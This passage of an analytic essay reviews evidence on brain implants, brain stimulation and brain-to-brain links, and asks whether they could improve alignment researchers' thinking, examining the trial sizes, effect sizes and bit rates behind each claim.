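For T15, the implant was eight times faster than anything else he had, but it would slow down an able-bodied researcher. The researcher in the Amdahl example spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on input and output. If all 8 hours were spent typing at 120 words a minute, the same typing would take about 17 hours at T15's speed, and the week's work would take 49 hours.

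A more reasonable hope is that a healthy person could use an implant in addition to their hands. Alex does something similar when he plays Counter-Strike, a shooting game. His old controller, a joystick worked by mouth, let him either move or aim. He now moves with the joystick while aiming with the implant. This is encouraging, and it is the best evidence in these trials that an implant can add to another form of control. But an able-bodied player can already move with one hand and aim with the other, and nobody has shown that an implant adds anything useful for a person with two working hands.

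### Other implants, and how long they last

Synchron, an American company, makes an implant that doesn't require opening the skull. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians, describes how surgeons pass a stent carrying 16 electrodes through the jugular vein and into a large vein next to the motor cortex. A wire connects it to a receiver under the skin below the collarbone. In SWITCH, Synchron's Australian study, four severely paralysed people used the device at home to communicate and do everyday digital tasks, and were followed for up to 12 months. *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices* reports no serious harm from the device. The operation is gentler than opening the skull, but 16 electrodes inside a vein pick up much less than hundreds placed among the neurons.

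Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that sits on the surface of the brain without piercing it. The FDA cleared the film in 2025 for up to 30 days of use, which is long enough to map a patient's brain around the time of an operation but too short for someone who would rely on it for years to write emails.

Chinese researchers have tested a similar flexible electrode grid. In *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, one participant practised for 12 days and could steer a cursor without assistance from the seventh day. The best score was 1.13 bits per second on a task with eight targets and 4.15 on a grid with 255. The same person used the same implant for both tasks, but a correct choice conveys 3 bits with eight targets and 8 bits with 255. Comparisons of bit rates between companies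 that use different target grids are therefore rough at best.

In June 2026, Paradromics implanted its Connexus device in its first long-term participant, a Michigan woman in her 60s. Motor neuron disease has badly affected her speech, though her husband can often understand her. By September the system was turning words she chose herself into text and a synthetic voice, and she talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The company quotes two sentences that came out without a mistake but gives no speed or error rate. It also says it can distinguish the neural activity of attempted speech from that of imagined speech, which a person produces silently without trying to move. If that holds up, people could dictate without the effort of mouthing words. In September, Neuralink also showed a participant's imagined speech being turned into audio in the voice he had before his illness, according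 to Myle in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute.

Paradromics also advertises a rate of more than 200 bits per second, twenty times the best cursor score. The company measured this ten months after implanting a device, and before it had its first long-term human participant, so the figure must come from an animal. The figure is the amount of information the device can transmit from a brain, which is far more than anyone has deliberately sent through such a device.

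Implants look more durable than they did a few years ago. More than 90% of T15's electrodes still detected spikes after 19 months, and his decoder kept retraining itself in the background to follow slow changes in the signal. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) examined the same kind of array in 14 people and found that most arrays could still be used to decode intended movements, in some cases after 7.3 years. A researcher might well want an implant for longer than that, and replacing one means another operation.

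*Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* covers the 14 adults who received BrainGate implants between 2004 and 2021. They lived with the devices for a combined 12,203 days (about 33 years) and had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. That is about two events per person per year, with a serious one every five or six years. The most common event was skin irritation around the socket, which a wireless implant would avoid. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device.

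However, 14 people is a small sample for such a conclusion. If the true risk of death or permanent harm were 19%, a group of 14 would have no such cases about one time in twenty. For a group of four, like Synchron's patients, the same would be true if the risk were 53%. That uncertainty strengthens Bostrom's objection to operating on healthy people.

### How much of the improvement comes from AI

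Some of the apparent improvement in brain reading comes from software that guesses better. A language model can turn a doubtful string of sounds into a plausible sentence because English is predictable. One of T15's misread sentences, which he rated as mostly correct, was about someone "creating a video game for killer whales", which is good English. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning is harder to spot than a garbled letter, and a tired reader could miss it. Language models also help least with unexpected words, and a researcher explaining a new idea uses many of them.

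Better decoders have mainly saved T15 time. A new network cut his daily cursor calibration from 17 minutes to 9, and another cut the typical wait for a finished sentence from 2.7 seconds to 1.8. Card and colleagues didn't formally compare the old and new speech decoders, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the new software and how much from practice or more training data.

An AI "copilot" works out what the user is probably trying to do and helps do it. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested two of them with EEG rather than an implant. One predicted which target the user was heading for and helped steer the cursor there. With its help, a paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the rate he managed alone. The other used a camera to find blocks on a table and helped him move them with a robotic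 arm, which he could not do alone.

At least 74% of his assisted hits were ones he would not have made in the same time unaided, and this required almost no improvement in his brain signals. This kind of assistance predates the current enthusiasm for AI. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016) reports a trial in which two people with implants used a robotic arm that did part of the grasping for them. The researchers randomised the order of assisted and unassisted sessions each day and did not tell the participants which was which, so the improvement was not simply due to practice or enthusiasm.

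Copilots do well in these tests because the user has only a few possible goals. A weak signal is enough to choose between eight targets on a screen or three blocks on a table. In research, the difficult part is often deciding what to aim for. A copilot that has seen thousands of similar projects might still make a good suggestion, but then the useful ability belongs to the AI system, and the researcher could get the same suggestion by typing a question.

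No one has published such a breakdown for Neuralink's cursor scores, so we don't know how much AI assistance contributes to them. A bit rate measures the person and the software together, so companies should report it with the assistance on and off.

### Reading the brain without brain surgery

Merge Labs is the best-funded company trying to build a brain-computer interface without putting electrodes in the brain. Its $252 million seed round funds an attempt to reach neurons with engineered molecules and exchange signals with them by ultrasound. Healthy people might accept such a device far more readily than an implant, which helps explain the investors' interest. But the method is still a research plan, and the size of the round is not evidence that it will work.

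Aleph, which also works with ultrasound, has already shown images of blood vessels. Busy neurons draw in more blood, so tracking the blood can reveal where the brain is active. Imaging the vessels is a first step towards this. The company would next have to show that it can follow changes in the blood while someone thinks, and then that it can decode something useful from those changes.

Blood also responds slowly to neural activity, over a second or more, while T15's decoder produces a new estimate every 80 milliseconds. A scanner that took one independent reading every two seconds would have to get 20 bits from each reading to reach 10 bits per second, which means telling apart about a million brain states. Ultrasound might be very good at showing which regions someone is using, or whether they are concentrating, but it looks much less promising as a replacement for a keyboard.

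Wearable devices are closer to ordinary use. The Priority Review's *Cognixion enrolls 30 adults with ALS in NIH-funded brain-computer interface study* (2026) reports that Cognixion, a California company, is enrolling 30 adults with ALS in a 12-week home study. The study, which has no results yet, compares the company's wearable BCI with the eye trackers the participants already use. More BCI studies should make this comparison, given how well an eye tracker did against T15's implant.

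### What a trial in paralysed people can tell us about researchers

These trials are small, and few have a control group. This hardly matters for restored function, because a placebo effect could not explain how a man went from 7 words a minute to 56, or why he kept talking this way for 3,801 hours. One participant is enough to prove that restoring function is possible, but it takes more to learn how often it works.

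Testing whether a device improves thinking requires a different trial design, because practice and expectation also raise test scores and a real effect might be only a few percent. Researchers would need a comparison group, or at least sessions with the device on and off in random order, as in the robotic arm study. They would also need problems the participants had not seen before.

None of these trials set out to make people better researchers. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes a typical trial, at the University of California, San Francisco, whose main outcomes are the safety of the device and whether brain signals can control equipment. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists studies of device control and speech, and planned work on vision, but nothing on memory or reasoning.

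The closest evidence on intellectual work is what participants have done with their restored abilities. T15 has his job, Arbaugh went back to school to study neuroscience, and a 23-year-old medical student named Sebastian uses his Neuralink implant for up to 17 hours a day, partly to annotate research papers. An alignment researcher who became paralysed could benefit just as much, and keeping an able person at work is very valuable. But nobody has tested whether any of these people thinks better than before.

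## Experiments that stimulate the brain to improve memory, learning or reasoning

Several teams have tried to improve thinking by stimulating the brain while people memorise, learn or make decisions. Most experiments with implanted electrodes involve patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors put electrodes in these patients' brains for some days to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to do memory tests during that time. This lets researchers stimulate the brain through implanted electrodes without operating just for an experiment. The drawbacks are that the doctors choose where the electrodes go, and that epilepsy often damages memory.

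### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

The hippocampus is a part of the brain involved in making new memories. Neurons in one area of it, CA3, send signals to neurons in a neighbouring area, CA1. Robert Hampson of Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and his colleagues recorded both areas while patients did a memory task, then fitted a mathematical model to the trials each patient got right. The model uses the activity in CA3 to predict when each site in CA1 should fire. In a later session, the equipment recorded from CA3, calculated the matching CA1 pattern, and delivered it to CA1 as small electrical pulses while the patient looked at a picture. The researchers aimed to supply the signal that a well-functioning hippocampus would have sent.

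*Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Beck, 2018) describes the first human trial, which had eight patients. In one task, patients saw a simple image such as a block of colour, waited briefly, and picked it out from four or five. Stimulation raised their scores by 37% over baseline. In another task, they tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation raised their scores by 35%. These are relative gains, so a person who went from 60% correct to 82% would have improved by 37%.

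The follow-ups are less impressive. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool. A third of each patient's trials had the model's pattern, a third had no stimulation, and a third had a wrong pattern, which was either random or meant for a different kind of picture. The wrong pattern was a control to test whether any stimulation would help, and it didn't help. Patients with impaired memory got 61.9% of trials right without stimulation, 75.5% with the model's pattern and 56.4% with a wrong one. Patients with normal memory went from 76.1% without stimulation to 83.0% with the model's pattern.

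Those are relative gains of 22% and 9%, which are probably overestimates. For one version of the device, the researchers left out pictures of buildings because they had already found that stimulation made patients worse at recognising them.

That version uses a fixed pattern for each category of picture (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles) instead of calculating a new one each time. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested it in 14 patients, 12 of whom also appear in the 2022 paper. They compared stimulated with unstimulated trials for each patient and category, for a total of 67 comparisons. Memory improved significantly in nine comparisons and got worse in five. With all categories combined, three patients improved and four got worse. Each comparison had only six or seven stimulated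 trials, and the researchers estimated its statistical power at about 10%, which means it would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten.

All three papers come from one collaboration and share some patients, so they aren't independent replications. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of memory prostheses, treats the original gain as a proof of concept that may or may not extend to larger groups and other tasks.

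### Catching the moments when memory fails

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) took a simpler approach in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*. They stimulated the brain only when the patient seemed about to forget something, and did not try to write a particular memory into it.

The 25 patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic to stop them rehearsing the words, and then tried to recall them. Over at least three sessions, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each patient to estimate from brain activity the chance that the patient would later remember the word on the screen. In a later session, the equipment stimulated the brain for half a second whenever that chance fell below 50%. This is called closed-loop stimulation, because brain activity determines when the current comes on. On other lists, the classifier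 kept running but the current stayed off, so the researchers could compare moments with similarly low estimates with and without stimulation.

The classifiers were not very accurate. Given one word that a patient later remembered and one that the patient forgot, they ranked the pair correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. Their baseline recall was about 26%, so the gain was around four percentage points, or half a word on a 12-word list if the gain applied equally to every word. Stimulating other areas reduced recall slightly, but the drop could easily have been chance.

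*Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, reported a larger sample of 47 patients, 14 of them from the earlier paper. In the 34 patients whose stimulation followed the classifier, recall was 10.4% higher on stimulated lists. The other 13 became an accidental control group because a labelling error had scrambled the data used to train their classifiers, so their stimulation came at random moments. Their recall was 3.4% lower on stimulated lists, a difference that could be due to chance.

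The direct comparison between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in twelve even if timing made no difference. The evidence that timing matters is therefore weaker than it looks. Nearly all the benefit came from electrodes close to white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring. Recall rose by 28% with stimulation at the third of sites nearest to white matter, and by about 1% with stimulation elsewhere. Dividing a modest sample into thirds can produce patterns by chance, so this one may not hold up in new patients. If it does, surgeons could get a much larger effect by aiming for those sites.

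Other evidence also suggests that timing matters. Stimulation on a fixed schedule has mostly failed to improve memory and has sometimes made it worse, according to *A Control-Theoretical System for Modulating Hippocampal Gamma Oscillations*. The proceedings of a think tank on deep brain stimulation, *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, describe stimulation that helped recall when the brain was encoding poorly and harmed it when the brain was encoding well.

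Everyone has lapses, including the best researchers, so a device that catches lapses might help anyone. But it works by returning a person to a state they already reach unaided. At most, a perfect version would let researchers work as well every day as they do on their best days, and Yudkowsky and TsviBT are asking for more than that.

### Faster responses from the internal capsule

Surgeons sometimes treat severe depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder by implanting DBS electrodes in the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres connecting the prefrontal cortex with deeper brain structures. *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* (Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2019) tested 14 such patients with their stimulators on and then, at least an hour later, off.

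The task measures cognitive control, the ability to suppress an automatic response when it is wrong. Patients saw a row of numbers and had to pick the one that differed from its neighbours. On the hard trials, the layout made them more likely to press the wrong button, which slowed them by 224 milliseconds on average. With stimulation, they were 34 milliseconds faster and made about as many errors, 1.74% against 1.69%.

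Practice can't explain this, because patients did the task with stimulation first, and practice would have made them faster the second time, without it. Tiredness could, but it is less likely because on another task a few minutes later, choosing between rewards, patients took longer to decide with stimulation on. That result also makes it less likely that stimulation just made them impulsive, a concern because DBS at this site can cause hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood.

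*Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans*, by Basu, Yousefi and colleagues, reports a similar effect in epilepsy patients. Of the 21 people in the paper, 12 received no stimulation, six received it on a random half of trials, and three received closed-loop stimulation, which came on when their responses slowed down. Both kinds made responses faster without changing accuracy, and closed-loop stimulation had the larger effect. Patients couldn't tell when the current was on, so expectation is an unlikely explanation. The comparison between the two methods is very preliminary, because only three patients received closed-loop stimulation.

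There is also supporting evidence from rats, which don't expect a treatment to work. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, rats had to follow a rule that changed without warning, and they responded faster as soon as the stimulation began.

So this effect is probably real. It is less clearly an improvement in cognitive control, since both human studies found that stimulation sped up easy trials about as much as hard ones. The effect is also small, and would save someone who made ten thousand of these decisions in a day less than six minutes.

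### Stimulation through the scalp

Methods that work from outside the skull are more practical for healthy researchers. Electrical stimulation passes a weak steady, alternating or randomly fluctuating current between electrodes on the scalp. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses magnetic pulses instead.

People who expect brain stimulation to make them sharper may try harder when they feel their scalp tingle. Good trials therefore include a sham group, whose members wear the same equipment but get little or no active stimulation. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the experimenters know who is in which group. Sham TMS is hard to make convincing because each real pulse clicks and taps the head, whereas stimulation with random electrical noise is easier to imitate.

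Roi Cohen Kadosh's group tested random noise stimulation in 72 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*). One group of 24 received stimulation over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the head, another 24 received it over the parietal cortex, further back, and the remaining 24 received sham stimulation. Everyone practised two kinds of invented arithmetic for half an hour a day over five days. In one kind they applied a rule to work out the answer, and in the other they memorised answers without knowing the rule.

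Frontal stimulation made people faster at the problems that had a rule. In the statistical model, the frontal group began the week solving these problems about half a second faster than the sham group, which took about three seconds. The gap then narrowed, though the narrowing was not quite statistically significant. Stimulation may therefore have helped people learn sooner without making them much faster in the end.

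Parietal stimulation gave a smaller advantage of about a third of a second, which was not significant. But the two estimates are too close, given their uncertainty, to show that frontal stimulation works better. Neither clearly helped participants memorise answers.

An earlier trial by Snowball and colleagues used the same kind of stimulation and training, and got broader results. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, a systematic review, reports that stimulated participants learned both kinds of problem faster than the sham group. Six months later they were still faster at calculation, including on problems they had not practised, which is the most encouraging result in this line of work. The 2025 trial reproduced the benefit for calculation but not for memorising, and it had no follow-up months later.

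TMS has had mixed results too. In *Lessons learned from an fMRI-guided rTMS study*, people compared numbers printed in different sizes. Active TMS made them better at processing the numbers when size and value agreed, as with a large 8 beside a small 3. It made no detectable difference on the harder trials, where size and value conflicted.

In *Control-theoretic integration of stimulation and electrophysiology for cognitive enhancement*, Singh, Cole and colleagues (2022) attribute the difficulties of electrical stimulation to small changes in neural activity and large differences between people. They propose adjusting the current to each person's brain activity as it changes. The review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* reports that several groups are building scalp systems of this kind for attention.

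### Why small published trials exaggerate

When effects are small, publication bias, the preference of journals for positive results, can make the published record badly misleading. A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be.

Suppose that stimulation really improves scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and that many laboratories each compare 24 stimulated people with 24 people given sham stimulation. The difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2/24), or about 0.29 standard deviations. It must therefore reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, which will happen in only about one in ten laboratories. If journals publish only those results, every published effect will be at least about 2.9 times the true one.

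A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials, which reduces random error. But if it pools only the published ones, it repeats their exaggeration in an estimate that looks more precise. Analysts can look for signs of missing trials and try to correct for them, but the correction depends on guesses about what is missing. It is more reliable for researchers to register their trials and main outcomes in advance, so that everyone can see which results were never published.

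### Who gains

An average gain is of little use to an alignment researcher if it comes mainly from people who performed poorly without stimulation. The 2022 hippocampal study gives results for six groups of patients, ordered here by their performance without stimulation.

| Patients | Number | Correct without stimulation | Correct with the model's pattern | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
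| Serious head injury, impaired memory | 3 | 51.5% | 75.1% | 23.6 |
| Milder head injuries, impaired memory | 5 | 58.6% | 69.0% | 10.4 |
| No head injury, normal memory | 6 | 68.6% | 79.2% | 10.6 |
| No head injury, impaired memory | 4 | 73.6% | 83.9% | 10.3 |
| Milder head injuries, normal memory | 2 | 81.1% | 91.3% | 10.2 |
| Serious head injury, normal memory | 4 | 84.9% | 84.6% | −0.3 |

The lowest group gained most and the highest gained nothing, as a sceptic would expect, but the four groups in between all gained about ten points, although their starting scores ranged from 59% to 81%. Two statistical effects also exaggerate the contrast between the lowest and highest groups. First, people who already get 85% right have less room to improve. Second, each patient had only about 30 to 50 unstimulated trials, so bad luck could easily make a starting score seven points too low, which would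 make the patient's gain look larger.

The 2024 study is less encouraging about enhancing able people. None of the four patients who had normal memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain improved in any category of picture, while five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one. Because the study had so little statistical power, the result for patients with normal memory is weak evidence that such people can't benefit, but it doesn't show that they can.

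Zacharopoulos and colleagues found a related pattern in healthy people. In the sham group, those with stronger connectivity between the frontal and parietal regions learned to calculate faster. Frontal stimulation mainly helped people with weaker connectivity, who caught up with or overtook the others. Stimulation worsened performance in one subgroup, defined by changes in brain chemistry and connectivity over the week.

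One possible explanation is stochastic resonance. A neuron fires only when its input crosses a threshold, so a weak signal may have no effect on it. Adding random noise will sometimes push the signal over the threshold. Noise doesn't help a signal that is already strong enough, and may obscure it. If the stimulation works this way, we should expect it to help poor learners most and good learners not at all. This would also fit Algernon's law, since a simple adjustment would help a brain working below its best but do little for one already at its best.

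Weak connectivity isn't the same as being bad at mathematics, however. The effect of stimulation remained when the researchers took participants' mathematical attainment into account. An excellent mathematician might have weak connectivity and benefit, but we don't know, because nobody in these trials was chosen for exceptional ability. Researchers in the field do seem to expect weaker performers to benefit more. *Frontoparietal control-default mode connectivity predicts TMS effects on cognitive control* tested TMS on three tasks, including one of working memory, and started from the hypothesis that people whose brain networks suggested lower performance at baseline would gain most.

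### From a test score to research

Of the implanted patients, the 12 with normal memory in the 2022 study are the closest to a healthy researcher. Their average score without stimulation was 76.1%, with a standard error of 4.3 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points (4.3 × √12). They gained 6.9 points with stimulation, or about 0.46 standard deviations.

On a normal curve, a gain of 0.46 standard deviations would move a member of this group from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, or from the 99th to the 99.7th.

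That is a respectable improvement on this test. If it carried over in full to general intelligence, which is a very optimistic assumption, it would add about 7 IQ points. That would take a researcher from 145 to 152, still far below TsviBT's target of 205.

There is little reason to expect the improvement to carry over to very different tasks. Psychologists call improvement on tasks much like the one a person practised "near transfer", and improvement on quite different tasks "far transfer". The untrained calculation problems in Snowball's trial are an example of near transfer. Far transfer would mean that the same people also became better at, say, finding the flaw in a proof. Zacharopoulos and colleagues looked for a much shorter step, to working memory and related abilities, and found no evidence of changes. They suspect that stimulation helped people sustain their attention.

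People with good memories tend to do well on other mental tests, which can make a memory gain look more promising than it is. Vocabulary scores also correlate with general intelligence, but teaching someone the answers to a vocabulary test doesn't make them better at geometry. A device can likewise raise one score without changing whatever makes the scores correlate.

Memory for word lists is also probably not what limits a researcher. The patients had to remember 12 unrelated nouns for less than a minute without writing them down, while a researcher can take notes and use a search engine. A better memory might still help, because people connect ideas they have in mind more easily than ideas in their files. Testing that would require problems that take people days to solve, but the longest training in any of these trials was half an hour a day for a week.

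## Experiments that send signals from one brain to another

The best reason to try linking two brains directly is that people know more than they can put into words. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) gives the examples of a skilled violinist who can't simply tell a novice how to move the fingers, and of brilliant teachers who struggle to express abstract scientific ideas. An experienced alignment researcher may have the same trouble explaining why a proposed solution feels wrong. If a link could carry such knowledge, a small group might come to share the judgement of its best member.

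### Two rats and two levers

In 2013, Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues connected pairs of rats through electrodes in the cortex (*A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*). One rat, the encoder, saw a light come on above one of two levers and pressed that lever for water. Software compared the firing of neurons in the encoder's motor cortex with an average recorded earlier, and converted the difference into electrical pulses in the motor cortex of the other rat, the decoder, with more firing producing more pulses. The decoder had the same two levers but no light to guide it, and had to press the lever the encoder had chosen.

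Decoders chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and did no better than guessing when the researchers unplugged the stimulation cable. In another task, the encoder used its whiskers to feel whether an opening was narrow or wide, and decoders got 62% right. They did equally well when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina.

A choice between two options that is right 64% of the time carries only 0.06 bits by the bit-rate formula. It is also doubtful that the decoder received anything like an intention to press a lever. The researchers had already trained it to press one lever after a train of pulses and the other after a single pulse, and it chose correctly 79% of the time during that training. It had learned to respond to a cue, and a buzz on the paw might have worked equally well. The rats did show a hint of cooperation. The encoder got extra water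 whenever the decoder was right, and the signal in the encoder's cortex became clearer after the decoder made a mistake, though this effect was barely statistically significant in each task.

Deadwyler and colleagues tried to transfer something an animal had learned. They recorded patterns of hippocampal activity from rats doing a short-term memory task and delivered them to rats that were new to it, which then performed better, according to the review *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*. This animal experiment comes closest to what alignment researchers would want. But the method resembles the memory prosthesis that Hampson tested in patients, and the patterns may have helped the new rats remember each trial without passing on what the trained rats knew about the task.

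### Networks of monkeys and rats

The same laboratory at Duke University later connected larger groups, which it called Brainets. *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015) describes the monkey version, in which three monkeys with implanted electrodes sat in separate rooms and moved a virtual arm towards a target in three-dimensional space. Each monkey controlled two of the three dimensions, so any two of them could complete the movement if the third stopped trying. Over 11 sessions, their success rate rose from 20% to 78%. All three had already practised this kind of control alone for a long time, so the improvement probably came from learning to work as a team.

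But nobody stimulated the monkeys' brains. The computer combined recordings from all three, and the monkeys could coordinate only through what they saw on their screens and the timing of their rewards. The 78% is an improvement on their own first session, not on what one monkey could do alone on the whole task.

The rat version did use stimulation. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) delivered one of two pulse patterns to four rats at once, then used software to identify the pattern from the rats' neural activity. The software was right 74% of the time with all four rats and 61% with one. In a relay, the researchers passed a pattern from the first rat to a second, then to a third and back to the first. All four readings were correct 35% of the time, or about 77% per step. A single rat managed all four steps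 16% of the time, and guessing would succeed 6% of the time.

The best-known task was weather forecasting. One rat received a pulse pattern for rising or falling temperature, and two others received one for air pressure. If the software read "temperature up" and "pressure down" from their brains, it sent all three rats a pattern meaning that rain had become more likely. Otherwise it sent the opposite pattern. The forecasts were right 41% of the time, compared with 17% without stimulation. However, the researchers had chosen the weather rule and the software applied it, so the rats only had to respond differently to two kinds of pulse.

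These groups beat individual rats, but adding rats also added neurons to record from, and the software became more accurate with more neurons. A single rat with four times as many electrodes might have done just as well, so that comparison is needed before crediting the result to brains working together.

### The first links between people

Human experiments have avoided surgery, mostly by reading brain activity with EEG and stimulating the brain with TMS. The first step was to link people to rats. In *Non-Invasive Brain-to-Brain Interface (BBI)*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2013) used a volunteer's EEG to trigger a burst of focused ultrasound, which stimulated an anaesthetised rat's motor cortex and made its tail move.

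Rao and Stocco's team then linked three pairs of people in buildings a mile apart. The sender could watch but not control a video game in which a pirate ship fired rockets at a city. To fire a cannon at a rocket, the sender imagined moving the right hand, which changes a rhythm that EEG can detect over the motor cortex. The computer then triggered a TMS pulse over the receiver's motor cortex, which made the receiver's hand jerk up and fall onto a touchpad, firing the cannon. In half the trials a friendly supply plane appeared instead, and the sender had to rest. The signal took about 650 milliseconds to get from the sender's brain to the receiver's hand.

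Rao and colleagues left at least 20 seconds between pulses for safety. One yes-or-no signal every 20 seconds carries at most 0.05 bits per second, 1/200 of Zheng and Meister's estimate for ordinary behaviour. The receiver didn't need to understand anything, because the pulse moved the hand directly.

Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent signals the receiver could perceive. A TMS pulse over the visual cortex can make a person see a phosphene, a flash of light that isn't there. The receiver noted when the flashes came and turned them into words using a code agreed in advance.

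Stocco and colleagues made the exchange more like a conversation in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (2015). The sender thought of an object, and the receiver tried to identify it from a list by choosing questions on a touchscreen. EEG read the sender's yes or no to each question, and TMS passed it to the receiver, who was meant to see a phosphene only if the answer was yes. With perfect answers, three well-chosen questions pick out one object from eight. This is an advance on making the receiver's hand jerk, because each question can depend on the previous answer, but the intelligence in the exchange still comes from the person choosing the questions.

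### BrainNet

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) added a third person and removed the touchscreen. Two senders and a receiver, in separate rooms, played a simplified Tetris. They only had to decide whether to turn a falling block upside down so that it would fit the gap in the row below.

1. The senders see the whole screen. The receiver sees the block but not the gap.

2. Each sender looks at one of two flickering lights. The light for "rotate" flashes 17 times a second and the light for "do not rotate" flashes 15 times a second. The visual cortex follows the flicker, so an electrode at the back of the head picks up a stronger signal at the frequency the sender is looking at. The computer takes about ten seconds to decide which it is.

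3. A magnetic coil behind the receiver's head gives one pulse for each sender, eight seconds apart for safety. "Rotate" produces a pulse strong enough to cause a phosphene. "Do not rotate" produces a weaker pulse, and the receiver sees nothing.

4. The receiver, who knows from the screen which sender each pulse belongs to, makes a choice by looking at another pair of flickering lights.

5. The block drops halfway. The senders see what the receiver chose and repeat the process, so the receiver has a chance to undo a mistake.

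Five groups of three healthy adults each played 16 blocks. On average they got 81.25% right, or 13 blocks out of 16, where guessing would get eight. With two options and this accuracy, the bit-rate formula gives

1 + 0.8125 log₂ 0.8125 + 0.1875 log₂ 0.1875 ≈ 0.30

bits per decision. This is only an illustration, since 81.25% is how often the group finished a block correctly after two rounds and four pulses, not how often a single message got through. Jiang and colleagues also measured directly how much the receiver's choices depended on each sender's, and found 0.34 bits for the more reliable sender and 0.05 for the other. Small samples inflate this kind of measure, in their case by an estimated 0.045 bits. Subtracting that leaves about 0.29 bits for the better sender and almost nothing for the worse one.

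BrainNet's two rounds take about a minute in total, so it conveyed roughly 0.005 bits per second. Someone who says "yes" when "no" was equally likely conveys a full bit in about half a second, roughly 400 times as fast, and the listener rarely mishears.

One sender in each group was less reliable because the software secretly reversed that person's answer in 10 of the 16 trials. Receivers gradually learned whom to trust. Their choices followed the good sender's more and more closely, while the bad sender's influence did not rise similarly. Jiang and colleagues see this as a step towards a social network of brains. But the receivers could see each flash, knew whose it was, and found out after every trial whether the block had fitted. The link delivered the evidence, and the receivers could use ordinary reasoning to decide whom to trust, as anyone could with two weather forecasters.

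The groups also did slightly worse than their better sender alone, on a measure that combines correct rotations with false alarms. The design made it hard for them to do better than that sender, because each sender could already see everything needed to solve the problem. BrainNet therefore can't show whether linked people could solve something that none of them could solve separately, as a team of alignment researchers would need to.

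### Mice that share a speed, and people who borrow a hand

Links between people's brains have hardly become richer since BrainNet. A 2021 review, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, found that they still carried binary information. *Mine or Yours?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that share their internal states, also describes the signals between people as simple and mostly binary, and says that deeper connections have only been proposed.

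There has been more progress in animals, thanks to optogenetics, in which researchers add genes to chosen neurons so that light can control them. One of its advantages, according to *Optogenetic Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), is that it can act on particular cells. In *An optical brain-to-brain interface supports rapid information transmission for precise locomotion control*, Lu, Wang and Luo (2020) used light to record neurons whose activity tracks one mouse's running speed and to stimulate the matching neurons in a second mouse, which then sped up and slowed down with the first. They reported an information rate about a hundred times that of earlier brain-to-brain links.

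This is the best evidence that the one-bit limit comes from the equipment. Speed varies continuously, and the second mouse didn't have to learn a code because the stimulated neurons already controlled its running. But that also makes the experiment closer to the hand jerk in Rao's experiment than to communication. The researchers had found a control that works the same way in every mouse, and there is no reason to expect one for a thought like "this proof has a gap".

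Some recent headlines describe controlling a brain implant from a computer, which is simpler than sending signals between two brains. Öz (2026), in *A Brain Implant in Korea Was Just Controlled From The US*, covers a device that delivers light and drugs inside a rat's brain. Researchers in Chicago used a computer to operate it in South Korea, with a delay of about 109 milliseconds. Öz also explains that optogenetics will be hard to bring to people because doctors would first have to deliver the light-sensitive genes safely.

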